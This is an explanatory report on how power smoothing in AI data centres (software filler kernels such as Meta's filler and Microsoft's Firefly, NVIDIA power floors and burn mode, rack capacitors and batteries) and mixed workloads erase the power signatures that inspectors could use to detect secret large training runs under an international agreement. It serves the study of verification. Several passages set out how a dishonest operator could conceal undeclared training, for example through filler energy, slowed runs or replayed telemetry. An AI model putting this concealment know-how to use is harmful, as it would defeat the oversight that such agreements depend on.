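# Power smoothing and mixed training-serving workloads: what they hide from inspectors of AI data centres

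## How synchronous training draws power and why inspectors measure it

Power smoothing is any measure that reduces the size or speed of changes in the electricity a data centre draws. Operators of AI data centres use it because training a large model makes their load rise and fall by tens of megawatts, often about once a second, which power grids handle badly. These swings could also help inspectors detect training. If governments agreed to limit the training of very large AI models, each would want to check that the others were not training one in secret, and a power meter on the supply cable is one of the simplest ways to check. Smoothing removes some of the variation the meter would record. Mixed workloads, in which training shares a site or even a chip with other work, obscure the signs of training in a different way.

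An AI data centre's electrical load comes mostly from accelerators, which are chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), that do the arithmetic of neural networks very fast. Accelerators mainly do two kinds of work, training and serving. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, by running the model on a large body of data and correcting it along the way. Serving, also called inference, runs the finished model to answer users' requests.

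### The training step

A training run repeats a short cycle, the training step, many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data and produces predictions. In the backward pass, the accelerators work back from the errors in those predictions to calculate the gradients, which are corrections that give the direction and size of the change to each parameter. In a large run, each accelerator typically handles only part of this work, so the accelerators then exchange and combine their gradients. Finally, the optimiser update applies the combined correction to the parameters.

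Serving needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current drawn by a single NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, under many workloads, and found that the optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. They expect the update to be limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch and store numbers. The arithmetic units then sit partly idle, and power dips briefly but deeply. A single GPU has no others to exchange gradients with, so this dip is separate from the one that appears when thousands of GPUs train together.

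That second dip comes from synchronous training, in which all accelerators compute, exchange results and start the next step together. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) traces the peculiar shape of training power to the rule that no accelerator can begin the next step until all have finished their share of the current one. While chips that finish early wait for the rest, and while the gradients cross the network, their arithmetic units have little to do and their power falls. Engineers try to overlap the exchange with ongoing computation, and the part they cannot overlap, called exposed communication, causes the dip. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), which describes a Meta cluster, attributes the cluster's synchronised power swings to exposed communication and adds that they reach the scale of the whole data centre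 when most of the GPUs work on one job.

A dip in one chip's power draw is negligible, but in synchronous training the chips dip together, so the swing in total load grows in proportion to their number. If each of 10,000 accelerators sheds 200 W at the same instant, the load drops by 2 MW. If the same chips dipped at random moments, their dips and peaks would mostly cancel, and the total would vary by something like 20 kW, a hundredth as much, because random variation grows only with the square root of the number of chips.

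*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that draws 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, which works out at 700 W and 140 W per GPU. The paper contrasts this with an ordinary cloud data centre, which runs millions of tiny jobs. Scheduling software staggers their starts, so the total power draw shifts over minutes or hours. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) reports that the largest training loads can swing by up to hundreds of megawatts within seconds.

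When one training job runs across several campuses, the power draw of every campus follows the same iteration clock, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026). Splitting a synchronous run among smaller sites therefore reduces the power swing at each site, but the swings still follow the same rhythm.

### One cycle in numbers

The power model that later work on detection has borrowed came from grid engineering. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, wanted to know whether training loads could set whole regional grids oscillating, and for that they needed a simple description of the load. Theirs has two phases per step, a high one for computing and a low one for synchronising. In slightly simplified form:

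- The step lasts T = 1 / (f₀(1 + ξ)) seconds. Here f₀ is the iteration cadence, the rate at which the run repeats its cycle, and ξ is a random deviation, redrawn at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
- For a share r of the step the cluster computes at its nominal power P.
- For the remaining share, 1 − r, it synchronises at about 0.7P.

Ko and Zhu take f₀ from a range of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz because grid monitors had linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. They set r between 55% and 80%, based on studies of GPU activity. The drop averages 30% and varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. They also add small, fast fluctuations within each phase.

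The table below shows one step for a hypothetical cluster whose accelerators draw 100 MW while computing, with a cadence of exactly 1 Hz and a compute share of 70%. It first uses Ko and Zhu's 30% drop, then the 80% drop in the example from Jensen and colleagues.

| Part of the step | What the accelerators do | Power, 30% drop | Power, 80% drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.7 s | Forward and backward passes | 100 MW | 100 MW |
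| 0.7 to 1.0 s | Gradient exchange and waiting | 70 MW | 20 MW |
| Average over the step | | 91 MW | 76 MW |

Even in the milder case, the load drops by 30 MW and recovers sixty times a minute. Cooling and other steady equipment add to the site's total power draw but not to the swing, so the swing is a smaller percentage of the load at the grid connection than at the racks.

Nobody outside the companies can currently resolve the wide gap between 30% and 80%. The 80% figure describes GPUs that fall from full power to idle. Ko and Zhu's 30% is an average over the synchronisation phase, and a run that overlaps more of its communication with computation would presumably dip less. Ko and Zhu say that measurements from the newest data centres are not public. They compared the shape of their curves with published traces and asked researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta to review them. These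 checks support the general pattern more strongly than they support any single parameter.

Real runs are also less regular than the table. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, adopt the model but let the frequency drift, since a single overheated GPU or congested network link can hold back every other chip for tens of seconds to hours. A detector tuned to one exact frequency then loses the signal. The cycle can also be much longer than one second. In a rack trace that Jensen and colleagues use as a test case, the largest dips come about 22 seconds apart. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) distinguishes three typical profiles: brief synchronisation dips, bursts of computing with short idle gaps, and a sustained square wave.

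The paper on SCADA telemetry (the slow readings that grid operators collect from substations) describes the exchange as a brief power spike, while the other sources describe a dip. On balance, the evidence supports a dip. The disagreement is not very important for an inspector, because a spike would also repeat once per step.

Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a smaller dataset, also produces a regular swing in power draw. Ko and Zhu give it a slower frequency, 0.3 to 0.7 Hz, and a deeper drop, about 80%. An agreement that banned only very large runs would still allow small training jobs and most fine-tuning, so detecting a regular swing at a site would not by itself establish a violation.

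### Why serving has no fixed beat

Serving a request takes two stages. In prompt processing, or prefill, the model reads the whole request at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy and draws a lot of power. In token generation, or decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Memory bandwidth limits this stage, so the chip does less arithmetic and draws less power.

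Ko and Zhu leave serving out of their model because they consider it intermittent, small in scale and mostly housed on separate low-power hardware. That may be adequate for studying grid oscillations, but not for telling training from serving, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of serving. Serving software adds requests to the batch and removes them at every generation step, so the length of each step and the work it involves keep changing, and the power draw has no stable frequency. New prompts arrive at random times and add short pulses of power. Many current models also route each token to a few of their many specialised sub-networks, so the work per step depends on what users ask.

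The resulting load fluctuates a lot, but not regularly. In the simulations of Kimpson and colleagues, serving put more fluctuating power than training did into the band around 1 Hz, but its strongest frequency stood out from the neighbouring ones by a factor roughly ten times smaller. Regularity therefore distinguishes training from serving, and an inspector who measured only the size of the fluctuations would mistake each for the other. Kimpson and colleagues deliberately made serving noisy, and they chose the amplitudes themselves rather than taking them from measurements of a real facility.

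Over a full day, serving load varies with user demand. It rises during the day and falls at night, at least where most users live in a few neighbouring time zones. A training run doesn't depend on user requests, so it has no such reason to slow down at night.

### The cues an inspector might use

These differences give a verifier, the outside party that checks what a data centre runs, six cues. The cues appear at very different timescales, and a cue's timescale determines which instrument can measure it and how easily engineering changes disturb it.

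| Cue | What produces it | Timescale | Coarsest instrument that could record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark of the optimiser update | A short stretch of memory-limited work in each step | A fraction of a step | A board-level probe, clamped to the supply cable of one accelerator |
| The beat | Alternation of computing and gradient exchange | About a second, sometimes tens of seconds | A rack or site meter with a few readings a second |
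| Start and stop ramps | A whole cluster taking up or dropping one job | Up to minutes, with days or weeks between them | A site meter |
| Steady high utilisation | A job that always has more data waiting | Hours to weeks | A site meter, or readings from the chips |
| No day-night rhythm | Work that does not depend on users | Several days | A site meter read hourly |
| Total energy | All the work added up | Weeks to months | A billing meter |

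*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a steep rise in power draw when training begins, a generally constant high draw for days or weeks, and a very large fall at the end if no other job is waiting. Shorter interruptions occur when the run saves a checkpoint (a copy of its state from which it can restart after a fault) or has a fault. Plenty of lawful activity looks similar from outside. Scientific simulations also run at full load for weeks, and power draw also falls when operators take clusters down for maintenance.

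Utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed that it actually delivers, is a less reliable way to tell training from serving than it seems. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use illustrative figures of 40% for training and 20% for serving, but warn that companies rarely publish the real numbers. An operator could slow training until its utilisation matched that of serving. With the illustrative figures, the run would take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which Scher and Thiergart think a determined state might well accept.

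Training also has a faint daily rhythm, because chips run slightly slower when the air is warmer. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 1 to 2% variation in throughput. The power curve is therefore never perfectly flat, but this variation is far too small to be mistaken for the daily swing of a busy chatbot.

Total energy is the least specific of the six. The 100 MW cluster in the example, averaging 91 MW, would use about 66 GWh in a 30-day month however much its power draw varied around that average. Heavy serving could use as much, so a verifier can estimate from total energy how much computing might have taken place, but can learn almost nothing about what kind it was. To learn more from it, the verifier needs a list of what the operator claims to have run.

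### Operator, verifier and the case for an outside sensor

The data centre's operator declares what work its accelerators are doing, and the verifier checks this declaration. Kimpson and colleagues treat the check as a statistical test between two hypotheses: either the site is running its declared serving over a background of small jobs, or a large training run has replaced the serving. Missing a training run defeats the purpose of the agreement, while a false alarm may lead inspectors to examine code that the operator is entitled to keep secret.

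Accelerators report telemetry such as power, temperature and utilisation several times a second at no extra cost, but inspectors can't rely on it because the operator controls the software that reads the sensors. As Gargiulo and Kulp explain, an operator could report values that no sensor measured, or replay a recording from a permitted job while a hidden one runs. Better statistics cannot fix this, since the replayed data would be an accurate record of the permitted job.

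Security features built into the chips might make such reports trustworthy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these features as one of six possible layers of verification, each meant to give largely independent assurance. Two more use devices outside the chips. Network taps copy the data passing between chips, and analogue sensors measure things like power draw. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

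Baker and colleagues are wary of the on-chip layer for now. The same chip would have to do the work and report on it, its designer or manufacturer may be from a country the verifier distrusts, and hardware flaws usually cannot be fixed after the chip leaves the factory. They estimate that replacing 4 million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate sensor avoids much of this because the verifier can build, seal and inspect it without changing the accelerator's design, and it could be added to existing sites.

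A power sensor cannot count operations. Baker and colleagues stress that no simple rule converts electricity into computation, because a chip's utilisation can range from under 1% to about 90% depending on the job. They propose using the sensors for compute accounting, in which the verifier adds up the computing a site could have done, subtracts what the declared work explains, and checks whether the remainder is big enough to hide a violation. They describe three ways to do this calculation.

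The simplest method counts the hours that chips were active and compares them with the hours the declared jobs would have taken if run efficiently. Ten thousand accelerators running for 30 days use 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs needed only 5 million, the operator must explain the other 2.2 million. A second method estimates the number of operations from the power draw and the chip's energy efficiency, which requires a careful model of that efficiency. The third checks whether each stretch of chip time shows the physical signature, such as the pattern of power over time, that the declared workload should produce. Smoothing affects this last method most because it alters the pattern itself. It can also distort the second method's estimate if the operator fills the dips with dummy computation, which draws power but does no useful work.

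The metering point, the place in the power path where the sensor sits, matters to all three. A few standard meters can cover an entire data centre, but their readings combine the accelerators' power with that of pumps, fans and network switches. Measuring each chip separately avoids this but might require thousands of sensors fitted inside redesigned servers. Wherever the meter sits, Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

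A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart had approached the same problem, which they called workload classification. They wanted to establish, without access to code, that a known set of chips was not taking part in a large training run. They would rely on high-level measurements such as power draw, utilisation and the traffic within and between servers. In the default version, the verifier records many kinds of work on its own chips, fits a classifier to the recordings and applies it to the operator's site. They doubt that this would be reliable, because the operator may use different chips, software and model designs from those in the recordings, and may also be disguising the work. They suspect that running training 20% slower could be enough to make it resemble serving on some measures.

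Their remedy is to let inspectors see the code briefly. The inspectors confirm that the chips are running an approved job, record its signature, and leave. After that, the verifier checks only whether the readings still match. Cheating becomes much harder, because the operator must imitate one particular job on that particular hardware, whereas before it only had to avoid looking like training. But the inspectors need access to some of the most sensitive material a company or state possesses, and they must come back whenever the operator introduces a new kind of workload. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might even have to live on site for a time with restricted communication home.

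Baker and colleagues would reduce that intrusion on the operator by recording the signatures on the verifier's own hardware, if it is similar enough to the operator's for the signatures to apply to both. When the two proposals appeared, it was still unclear how stable such signatures are. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) has since reported what appears to be the first test of a signature check against disguised training. On a single GPU, the check worked as long as the reference recordings were complete and honestly made.

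All of these proposals assume that the work still leaves marks in the physical record, but both ordinary engineering and deliberate concealment can remove them. Honest operators smooth their load because power swings endanger the grid and their own equipment, and they mix training with serving because idle accelerators are expensive. Once most honest sites no longer show training's regular power swings, a verifier cannot treat a flat power curve as suspicious. A dishonest operator can go further and reshape the training run itself, though this usually lowers throughput or requires extra computation to reach the same result. Which cues survive ordinary engineering, and which survive a deliberate attempt to remove them? The answers may depend on the timescale, since a capacitor that fills a dip of a third of a second barely changes the month's electricity bill.

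## Dummy computation and power floors that fill the dips

Meta's engineers encountered the power swings while training the Llama 3 language models on up to 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, explains that tens of thousands of chips can raise or lower their power together, for example when they all wait for a checkpoint to finish or for data from one another, or when the whole job starts or stops. This can change the data centre's load by tens of megawatts almost instantly. Meta described the swings as a continuing problem for its larger future models.

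The job was interrupted 466 times in one 54-day stretch, nearly nine times a day, and only 47 of those interruptions were planned. Meta still kept the job doing useful training more than 90% of the time. If that figure holds for the same 54 days, the average interruption took at most about 17 minutes from useful training. The power ramps that a site meter might record therefore came several times a day, not only at the beginning and end of the run.

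Engineers' early solution was to run dummy computation on waiting chips. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) reports that engineers added a setting to PyTorch, a widely used training framework, that generated dummy workloads to even out the power draw. The setting's name included the words "no powerplant blowup". Such a workload is a filler kernel, meaning a kernel (a small program that runs on an accelerator) that does arithmetic only to keep the chip's power up while the real job waits.

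### Meta's always-on filler

Meta has since built a more refined filler for a 150 MW site with about 83,000 GB200s, NVIDIA accelerators that can draw up to 1,200 W each. According to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, the engineers decided against a filler triggered by events, which would have started when the training software reached a point where power was about to drop and stopped when computing resumed. Getting those signals would have required substantial changes to PyTorch, which the engineers considered too intrusive.

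Meta also considered triggering the filler from power readings, but the readings came too slowly. Each rack's power supply measures power every tenth of a second and averages the measurements over a full second, and the logging system collects that average only every few seconds. A dip lasting a third of a second would be over before the filler could respond, so Meta chose a filler that runs all the time.

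A second program running constantly on the same chip would normally slow the first, because both would compete for memory. Meta's filler avoids most of this competition by working only on numbers held in registers, the tiny stores next to the arithmetic units, so it takes up no cache or main memory. It feeds these numbers to the tensor cores, specialised units for multiplying matrices. The two programs can still compete, mainly for the processing units.

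To limit that competition, the filler times its own instructions. If they take longer than a calibrated threshold, the training job probably needs the same hardware, so the filler stops running on that streaming multiprocessor, one of the chip's many processing blocks. It therefore interferes little with the forward and backward passes. During the gradient exchange, when the tensor cores would otherwise sit idle, its instructions run at full speed and keep the power up.

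The filler can draw nearly 800 W per accelerator, about 78% of the 1,020 W limit Meta eventually set for the chips. If all 83,000 chips ran it at that level at once, it would draw about 66 MW. Meta measured a performance loss of under 3%, and users can turn the feature on with a single setting.

Meta reports in a chart caption that the filler "completely mitigated" the pulses from training on a cluster spanning the site. The paper's stated aim was only to reduce the swings to a safe level, and its text gives no figure for what remained. A residual swing of 1 or 2% could satisfy a grid operator, but it would still repeat at every training step for weeks, and an outside meter might be able to detect it.

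Some smoothing happens without any filler. Meta found that even in synchronous training, the chips' power peaks are a few milliseconds apart, which blurs the fastest fluctuations. These offsets barely change a dip that lasts hundreds of milliseconds, so the regular pattern of dips remains.

### Production data and a filler that starts on demand

Microsoft built the kind of triggered filler that Meta decided against. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes this filler alongside hardware remedies. It includes power readings from a large production training job on racks of NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

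They report that a GPU can draw close to its rated power while computing and close to its idle power while communicating. That drop is closer to the 80% in the earlier example than to Ko and Zhu's 30%. The fluctuations in the production trace were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz (cycles of five seconds to a third of a second), a wider range than the 0.5 to 1.5 Hz that Ko and Zhu assumed.

These frequencies are a problem for power grids. Below about 1 Hz, regions joined by long transmission lines can swing against each other, and from about 1 to 2.5 Hz, generators in the same or neighbouring plants can do the same. Turbine shafts twist at higher frequencies, from about 7 Hz to more than 100 Hz. In January 2019 an unstable generating unit in Florida drove an oscillation with a force of roughly 200 MW, and it stopped only when operators took the unit out of service. Choukse and colleagues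 warn that the synchronous part of a large training load could be much larger than that force.

A utility may therefore limit how fast a data centre's load rises or falls, how far it fluctuates over short periods, and how much it fluctuates within a frequency band. Choukse and colleagues give 0.1 to 20 Hz as an example of such a band. Training iterations usually repeat at frequencies within that range, so an operator who meets the limit must suppress the signal that an inspector would look for.

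Microsoft's filler software, Firefly, runs alongside the training job on the same GPU. It checks the chip's activity about every millisecond and starts multiplying matrices when activity falls below a set level. Power drops when the computing kernels end, which may not be when a communication kernel begins, so Microsoft did not use the start of communication as the trigger. Ordinary GPU telemetry was also too slow, because it gives reliable readings only every 100 milliseconds, and smoothing a 20 Hz swing requires adding work every 50 milliseconds.

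Stopping the filler is harder than starting it because the chip's activity counters cannot separate the filler's work from the training job's. Firefly must therefore pause from time to time to check whether training has resumed. Each delay in stopping the filler slows the training job, but Choukse and colleagues kept the slowdown below 5%. Firefly could raise a GPU's draw to its rated power.

Firefly has other drawbacks. It occupies processor cores that training may need for other tasks, and a fault in the filler can crash the training job. Many cloud customers control their rented GPUs directly, so the provider needs their cooperation to run Firefly. The filler may also need retuning when the training job changes, to keep the job's power pattern "well hidden". Choukse and colleagues mean hidden from the grid, but an operator trying to conceal a run from inspectors would want the same result.

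*A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, from Oracle, another cloud provider, describes a filler that avoids the pauses. It repeatedly sends the GPU a tiny task and times how long the task takes. A long wait means the training job is busy, so the filler yields within about 5 milliseconds. Oracle demonstrates the method on a synthetic workload and claims minimal slowdown without giving a number. It says even a 5% slowdown could be too expensive on a run lasting hundreds of days, so operators have a strong reason to keep improving these fillers.

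### Controls inside the accelerator

NVIDIA has also built smoothing into the chips. In a tuning guide for GB200 systems, NVIDIA's *Power and Thermals*, the company says that jobs starting and stopping together had caused failures at utilities, in transformers and in backup power supplies. Microsoft helped develop the feature, according to BrijeshW (2025), in *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters*, a post on a Microsoft blog. It has three main controls on the GB200:

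- Ramp limits cap how fast the chip's power may rise when work begins and fall when it ends.
- A power floor keeps the chip's draw above a chosen minimum. If the real work draws less, the chip burns the difference.
- A stop-delay timer determines how long the chip stays at the floor after all work has stopped, before its power starts to ramp down.

The chip's own power controller applies these limits, so the floor can take effect very quickly. NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information*, part of the documentation for the company's GPU management software, lists ramp rates and power floors among the values in a smoothing profile. Customers can select a profile from within the machine, and a cloud provider can select one from outside it without the customer's help. A verifier therefore cannot assume that two sites with the same chips smooth their load equally.

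The later GB300 system handles the start and end of a job in slightly different ways. At the start, it sets a low cap on each GPU's power and raises the cap gradually, according to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*. NVIDIA says power generation can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase in demand.

When a job ends, the GB300 uses burn mode. Once software detects that a GPU's average power has fallen to idle levels, it switches on a hardware power burner, which holds the draw constant in case the job resumes. If it does, the burner switches off at once. Otherwise, the burner lowers the power at a rate the grid can handle and then switches off. For rapid swings between the start and end of a job, the GB300 relies on capacitors in the rack's power supplies.

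Choukse and colleagues tested the GB200 controls with an artificial load that switched between high and low power in a square wave. They set the floor at 65% of the chip's rated power and recorded the gradual rise, the steady phase, the delay at the floor and the gradual fall. The controls worked, but a square wave is much simpler than real training, so the researchers also fed their H100 production trace into Microsoft's power simulator with a 90% floor. The simulated job used 10.5% more energy.

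A floor adds more energy when the original dips are deeper. The table below applies both floors to the hypothetical cluster from the previous section, which draws 100 MW for 70% of each one-second step. It assumes the accelerators run at their rated power while computing.

| Drop without smoothing | Floor | Lowest power | Average power | Added energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 70 MW | 91 MW | |
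| 30% | 65% | 70 MW | 91 MW | 0% |
| 30% | 90% | 90 MW | 97 MW | 6.6% |
| 80% | None | 20 MW | 76 MW | |
| 80% | 65% | 65 MW | 89.5 MW | 17.8% |
| 80% | 90% | 90 MW | 97 MW | 27.6% |

A 65% floor has no effect on a job whose power never falls below 70%. A 90% floor makes the two very different jobs look the same, though both still dip by 10 MW once a second. The GB200's built-in floor cannot be set above 90%, so it cannot remove these dips by itself.

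The floor also does not limit peaks. A GPU may exceed its rated power for about 50 milliseconds, as long as its average over a second stays within the limit. The lowest peak limit available on the GB200 is 110% of rated power, so with the 90% floor the possible range is still at least 20% of rated power. Choukse and colleagues note that a 100 MW job could not meet a utility's 10 MW limit with this feature alone.

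In Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), Drew Baglino says that a 1 GW facility may draw 1.5 GW for a split second. His company, Heron Power Electronics, is developing equipment to manage such fluctuations. Choukse and colleagues, however, say that most systems are designed so that GPU peaks do not show beyond the rack's power supplies, although some designs may let them through. Fortune also reports that the swings strain data centres' own equipment, which gives operators a reason to smooth their load even where no utility requires it.

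The chip's smoothing hardware also wears out. The GB200 has a counter that tracks how much of the feature's life has been used. Choukse and colleagues consider the expected life reasonable for a GPU that stays in service for about five years, but acknowledge that only use in real training will show how long it lasts. Oracle estimates that such features last one to two years on some newer NVIDIA racks, depending on use, and does not consider them a practical long-term solution. Neither assessment is independent, because Oracle was promoting its own software and NVIDIA helped write the more favourable estimate. If Oracle is right, software fillers will remain common even on newer chips.

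### How the remedies compare

Choukse and colleagues grade software fillers, the GPU's built-in smoothing and energy storage in the rack, based on their own judgement rather than test scores. High grades are better in every category except energy, cost and dependence on the developer, where low grades are better.

| | Software filler | Built-in GPU smoothing | Storage in the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
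| Reliability | Medium | High | High |
| Training performance | Medium | Medium | High |
| Energy use | High | High | Low |
| Cost | Medium | Low | High |
| Ability to meet the strictest limits | High | Medium | High |
| Dependence on the developer | High | Medium | Low |
| Lifetime | High | Medium | High |

The paper recommends combining the remedies. Storage in the rack would absorb the repeated swings, while software or the GPU's own controls would handle ramps and take over whenever the storage ran out of capacity. Larger batteries could support future sites. An operator who did this would weaken both the swings and the ramps, using different equipment for each.

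They also want a backup system that monitors power throughout the data centre for swings at dangerous frequencies. If the other measures failed to remove a regular swing, the system would first slow or reshape the load, and might eventually disconnect part of it. An operator with this system would have a continuous record of any regular swings that remained. Inspectors might want this record, but it would come from the operator's instruments and could be falsified like any other telemetry.

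### Which cues the controls remove

Fillers and power floors weaken the beat by raising power during the gradient exchange. How much of the beat remains depends on the control. The GB200's highest floor still leaves a dip of up to 10% of rated power, whereas Firefly can hold a chip at its full rating. For a chip limited to 1,020 W, Meta's figure of nearly 800 W falls between the two floors in the table, but the filler may add to the power used for communication.

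Dummy computation may also make the optimiser update harder to detect from power draw. Meta's filler uses the tensor cores and almost no memory, so it could presumably keep running through this memory-limited stage and fill the dip. The Meta paper reports no measurement of the update with the filler on, and a filler tuned only to protect the grid might not fill such a short dip.

Ramp limits and burn mode make a site's power rise and fall gradually instead of suddenly when a job starts and finishes. The total change in power is the same, so a site that goes from idle to full load over several minutes has still plainly started something large. But the verifier loses the evidence that thousands of chips started or stopped at the same moment.

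A short interruption can disappear from the power record because a job that pauses to save a checkpoint and resumes before the stop-delay timer runs out never falls below the power floor. A restart after a fault takes longer. An operator would have to keep thousands of idle chips drawing power throughout to mask a 17-minute interruption, the upper limit for the Llama 3 average. Grid protection requires only a slow decline in power, so longer interruptions should remain visible at many honest sites.

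The slower cues remain, and some become stronger. A smoothed training run still draws high power day and night, and its average power is higher than before. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the cooling system has more heat to remove, though at a steadier rate. These cues are not specific to training, since a chip running dummy computation for an hour produces about as much heat as one doing useful work at the same power.

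Filler makes readings from the chip harder to interpret. The tensor cores look busy although they produce nothing useful, and when Choukse and colleagues wrote, the chip had no activity or power counters for individual programs. Oracle adds that an active GPU's power draw can vary greatly with its clock speed and the kernels it runs. In the simulation with the 90% floor, the added energy alone would inflate an estimate of computation based on electricity use by 10.5%.

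Dummy computation responds to activity on the chip and power floors respond to the chip's power draw, so a surprise inspection would find the same flattened load as a scheduled one.

A dishonest operator can also use filler to explain away energy spent on undeclared work. With a 90% floor, the hypothetical cluster burns an average of 6 MW on filler for a job whose power dips by 30%, and 21 MW for a job whose power dips by 80%. Both jobs then have the same power curve. If the operator declares 21 MW of filler, a verifier who doesn't know how deep the original dips were cannot tell whether all of it was filler or 15 MW went to undeclared work.

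## Capacitors and batteries between the chips and the grid

Dummy computation fills the dips in power by wasting electricity, which at gigawatt scale costs tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Storage avoids most of this waste. A capacitor or battery in the power path charges while the chips exchange gradients and discharges while they compute, so the cables upstream carry close to the average power. Engineers call such a device a low-pass filter because it lets through slow changes in power but not fast ones.

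Behind-the-meter storage, which sits between a power meter and the accelerators, can therefore remove the regular power swings of training from the meter's readings without any change to the training job. It also removes the irregular second-by-second fluctuations of serving, so training and serving look more alike.

### The energy in one training step

Suppose a chip computes for a share c of each step, the step lasts T seconds, and the chip's power falls by D watts for the rest of it. Its average power is then (1 − c)D below its computing power. To hold the upstream side at that average, the store has to do the following in every step:

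- While the chip computes, the store supplies the extra (1 − c)D watts for cT seconds.
- During the dip, the store absorbs the spare cD watts for (1 − c)T seconds.

Both come to the same amount of energy:

E = c(1 − c) · D · T

With a compute share of 0.7 and a one-second step, E is 0.21 × D joules (a joule is one watt for one second). A chip whose power swings by 300 W needs 63 J of storage, and one whose power swings by 800 W needs 168 J. The compute share makes little difference, since c(1 − c) is 0.25 at its highest and still 0.16 when c is 0.8. The length of the step matters much more, since a 22-second cycle, like the one in the rack trace described earlier, would need 22 times as much storage as a one-second cycle of the same shape.

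For the hypothetical 100 MW cluster with an 80% drop, a one-second step needs 16.8 MJ (4.7 kWh) of storage, less than a tenth of a typical electric car battery's capacity. The power requirement is harder to meet, because the store must deliver 24 MW for 0.7 seconds, absorb 56 MW for 0.3 seconds, and switch between the two within milliseconds.

### Capacitors in the power shelf

NVIDIA's GB300 racks have capacitors in their power shelves, which convert the building's alternating current into direct current for the chips. The capacitors hold 65 J per GPU and take up about half of each power supply. If all 65 J were usable, they would just cover the 63 J that a 300 W swing requires over a one-second step, but only 39% of the 168 J for an 800 W swing. At best, they would reduce the 800 W swing to about 490 W.

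The usable amount is probably smaller, because a capacitor's voltage falls as it discharges and a power supply needs some minimum voltage to work. A capacitor that stops discharging at half its starting voltage has released three quarters of its energy, which here would be 49 J.

NVIDIA tested the new power supplies on a rack training Megatron, a large language model. Peak demand from the grid fell by 30%, and the rapid fluctuations became much weaker. That result probably depends on short bursts of computing. To cut the grid demand of a 1,000 W chip by 30%, the capacitors must supply 300 W, which drains their 65 J in 0.22 seconds. If a run computes for 0.7 seconds at a stretch, they would run out less than a third of the way through.

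Jensen and colleagues give an even lower limit, saying that the capacitors handle only fluctuations of up to 60 milliseconds. That is consistent with the 65 J figure, because 65 J could fully power a chip drawing 1,020 W, the limit Meta chose for its GB200s, for 64 milliseconds. So the shelf can remove fast spikes and shallow dips, but a deep dip that recurs every second should still be visible in the power drawn through the rack's supply cable unless the operator adds another form of smoothing.

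Operators have a commercial reason to want the capacitors anyway. They used to size a site's power equipment for the highest momentary draw. NVIDIA says storage lets them size it closer to the average and fit more racks into the same power budget. Santiago Grijalva, an electrical engineer at Georgia Tech, told Utility Dive that the technology was "a moderate big deal" because NVIDIA dominates the market, but added that it is limited to the company's high-end systems.

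### Batteries in the rack

A battery holds far more energy than a capacitor of the same size, so it can smooth longer power swings. EasyRider, which Jensen and colleagues built at Stanford, sits between a GPU rack and the cable that feeds its row, and it filters the rack's power in two stages. The first stage, a set of inductors and capacitors, weakens fluctuations above about 4 Hz. It stores too little energy to smooth anything longer than about 50 milliseconds, so a swing that repeats every second passes through this stage unchanged.

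The second stage is a lithium iron phosphate battery. When sensors detect a change in the rack's current, the battery immediately supplies or absorbs the difference, then reduces its contribution over tens of seconds. The upstream power therefore moves gradually to its new level and never changes by more than 10% of the rack's rating per second.

The team tested a 10 kW, 400-volt prototype on the production trace from Choukse and colleagues and on power readings taken while a small language model trained on two old GPUs. The prototype stayed within the ramp limit. It also kept the size of fluctuations faster than 2 Hz below a strict ceiling, which the team had chosen to resemble a grid operator's rule. The ceiling did not apply to a one-second beat, which has a frequency of 1 Hz.

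If every rack in the 100 MW cluster had an EasyRider, an 80 MW swing once a second would shrink to roughly 1.7 MW at the same frequency, according to an estimate from the battery's control equation. Dips 22 seconds apart would keep about a third of their depth, because changes that slow are close to what the filter lets through.

The battery also has to cope with a job that stops altogether, and this determines its size. Jensen and colleagues require a capacity of at least εP / (γβ), where P is the rated power, ε is the largest possible drop in power draw as a share of P, β is the permitted ramp per second as a share of P, and γ is the share of the battery's capacity the designer is willing to use. For a 1,000 W chip whose draw can drop by 800 W, with β at 0.1 and the charge held between 40% and 60%, the battery must absorb 8,000 J and therefore hold 40,000 J, or 11 Wh. That is more than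 200 times what the same chip needs for a one-second step.

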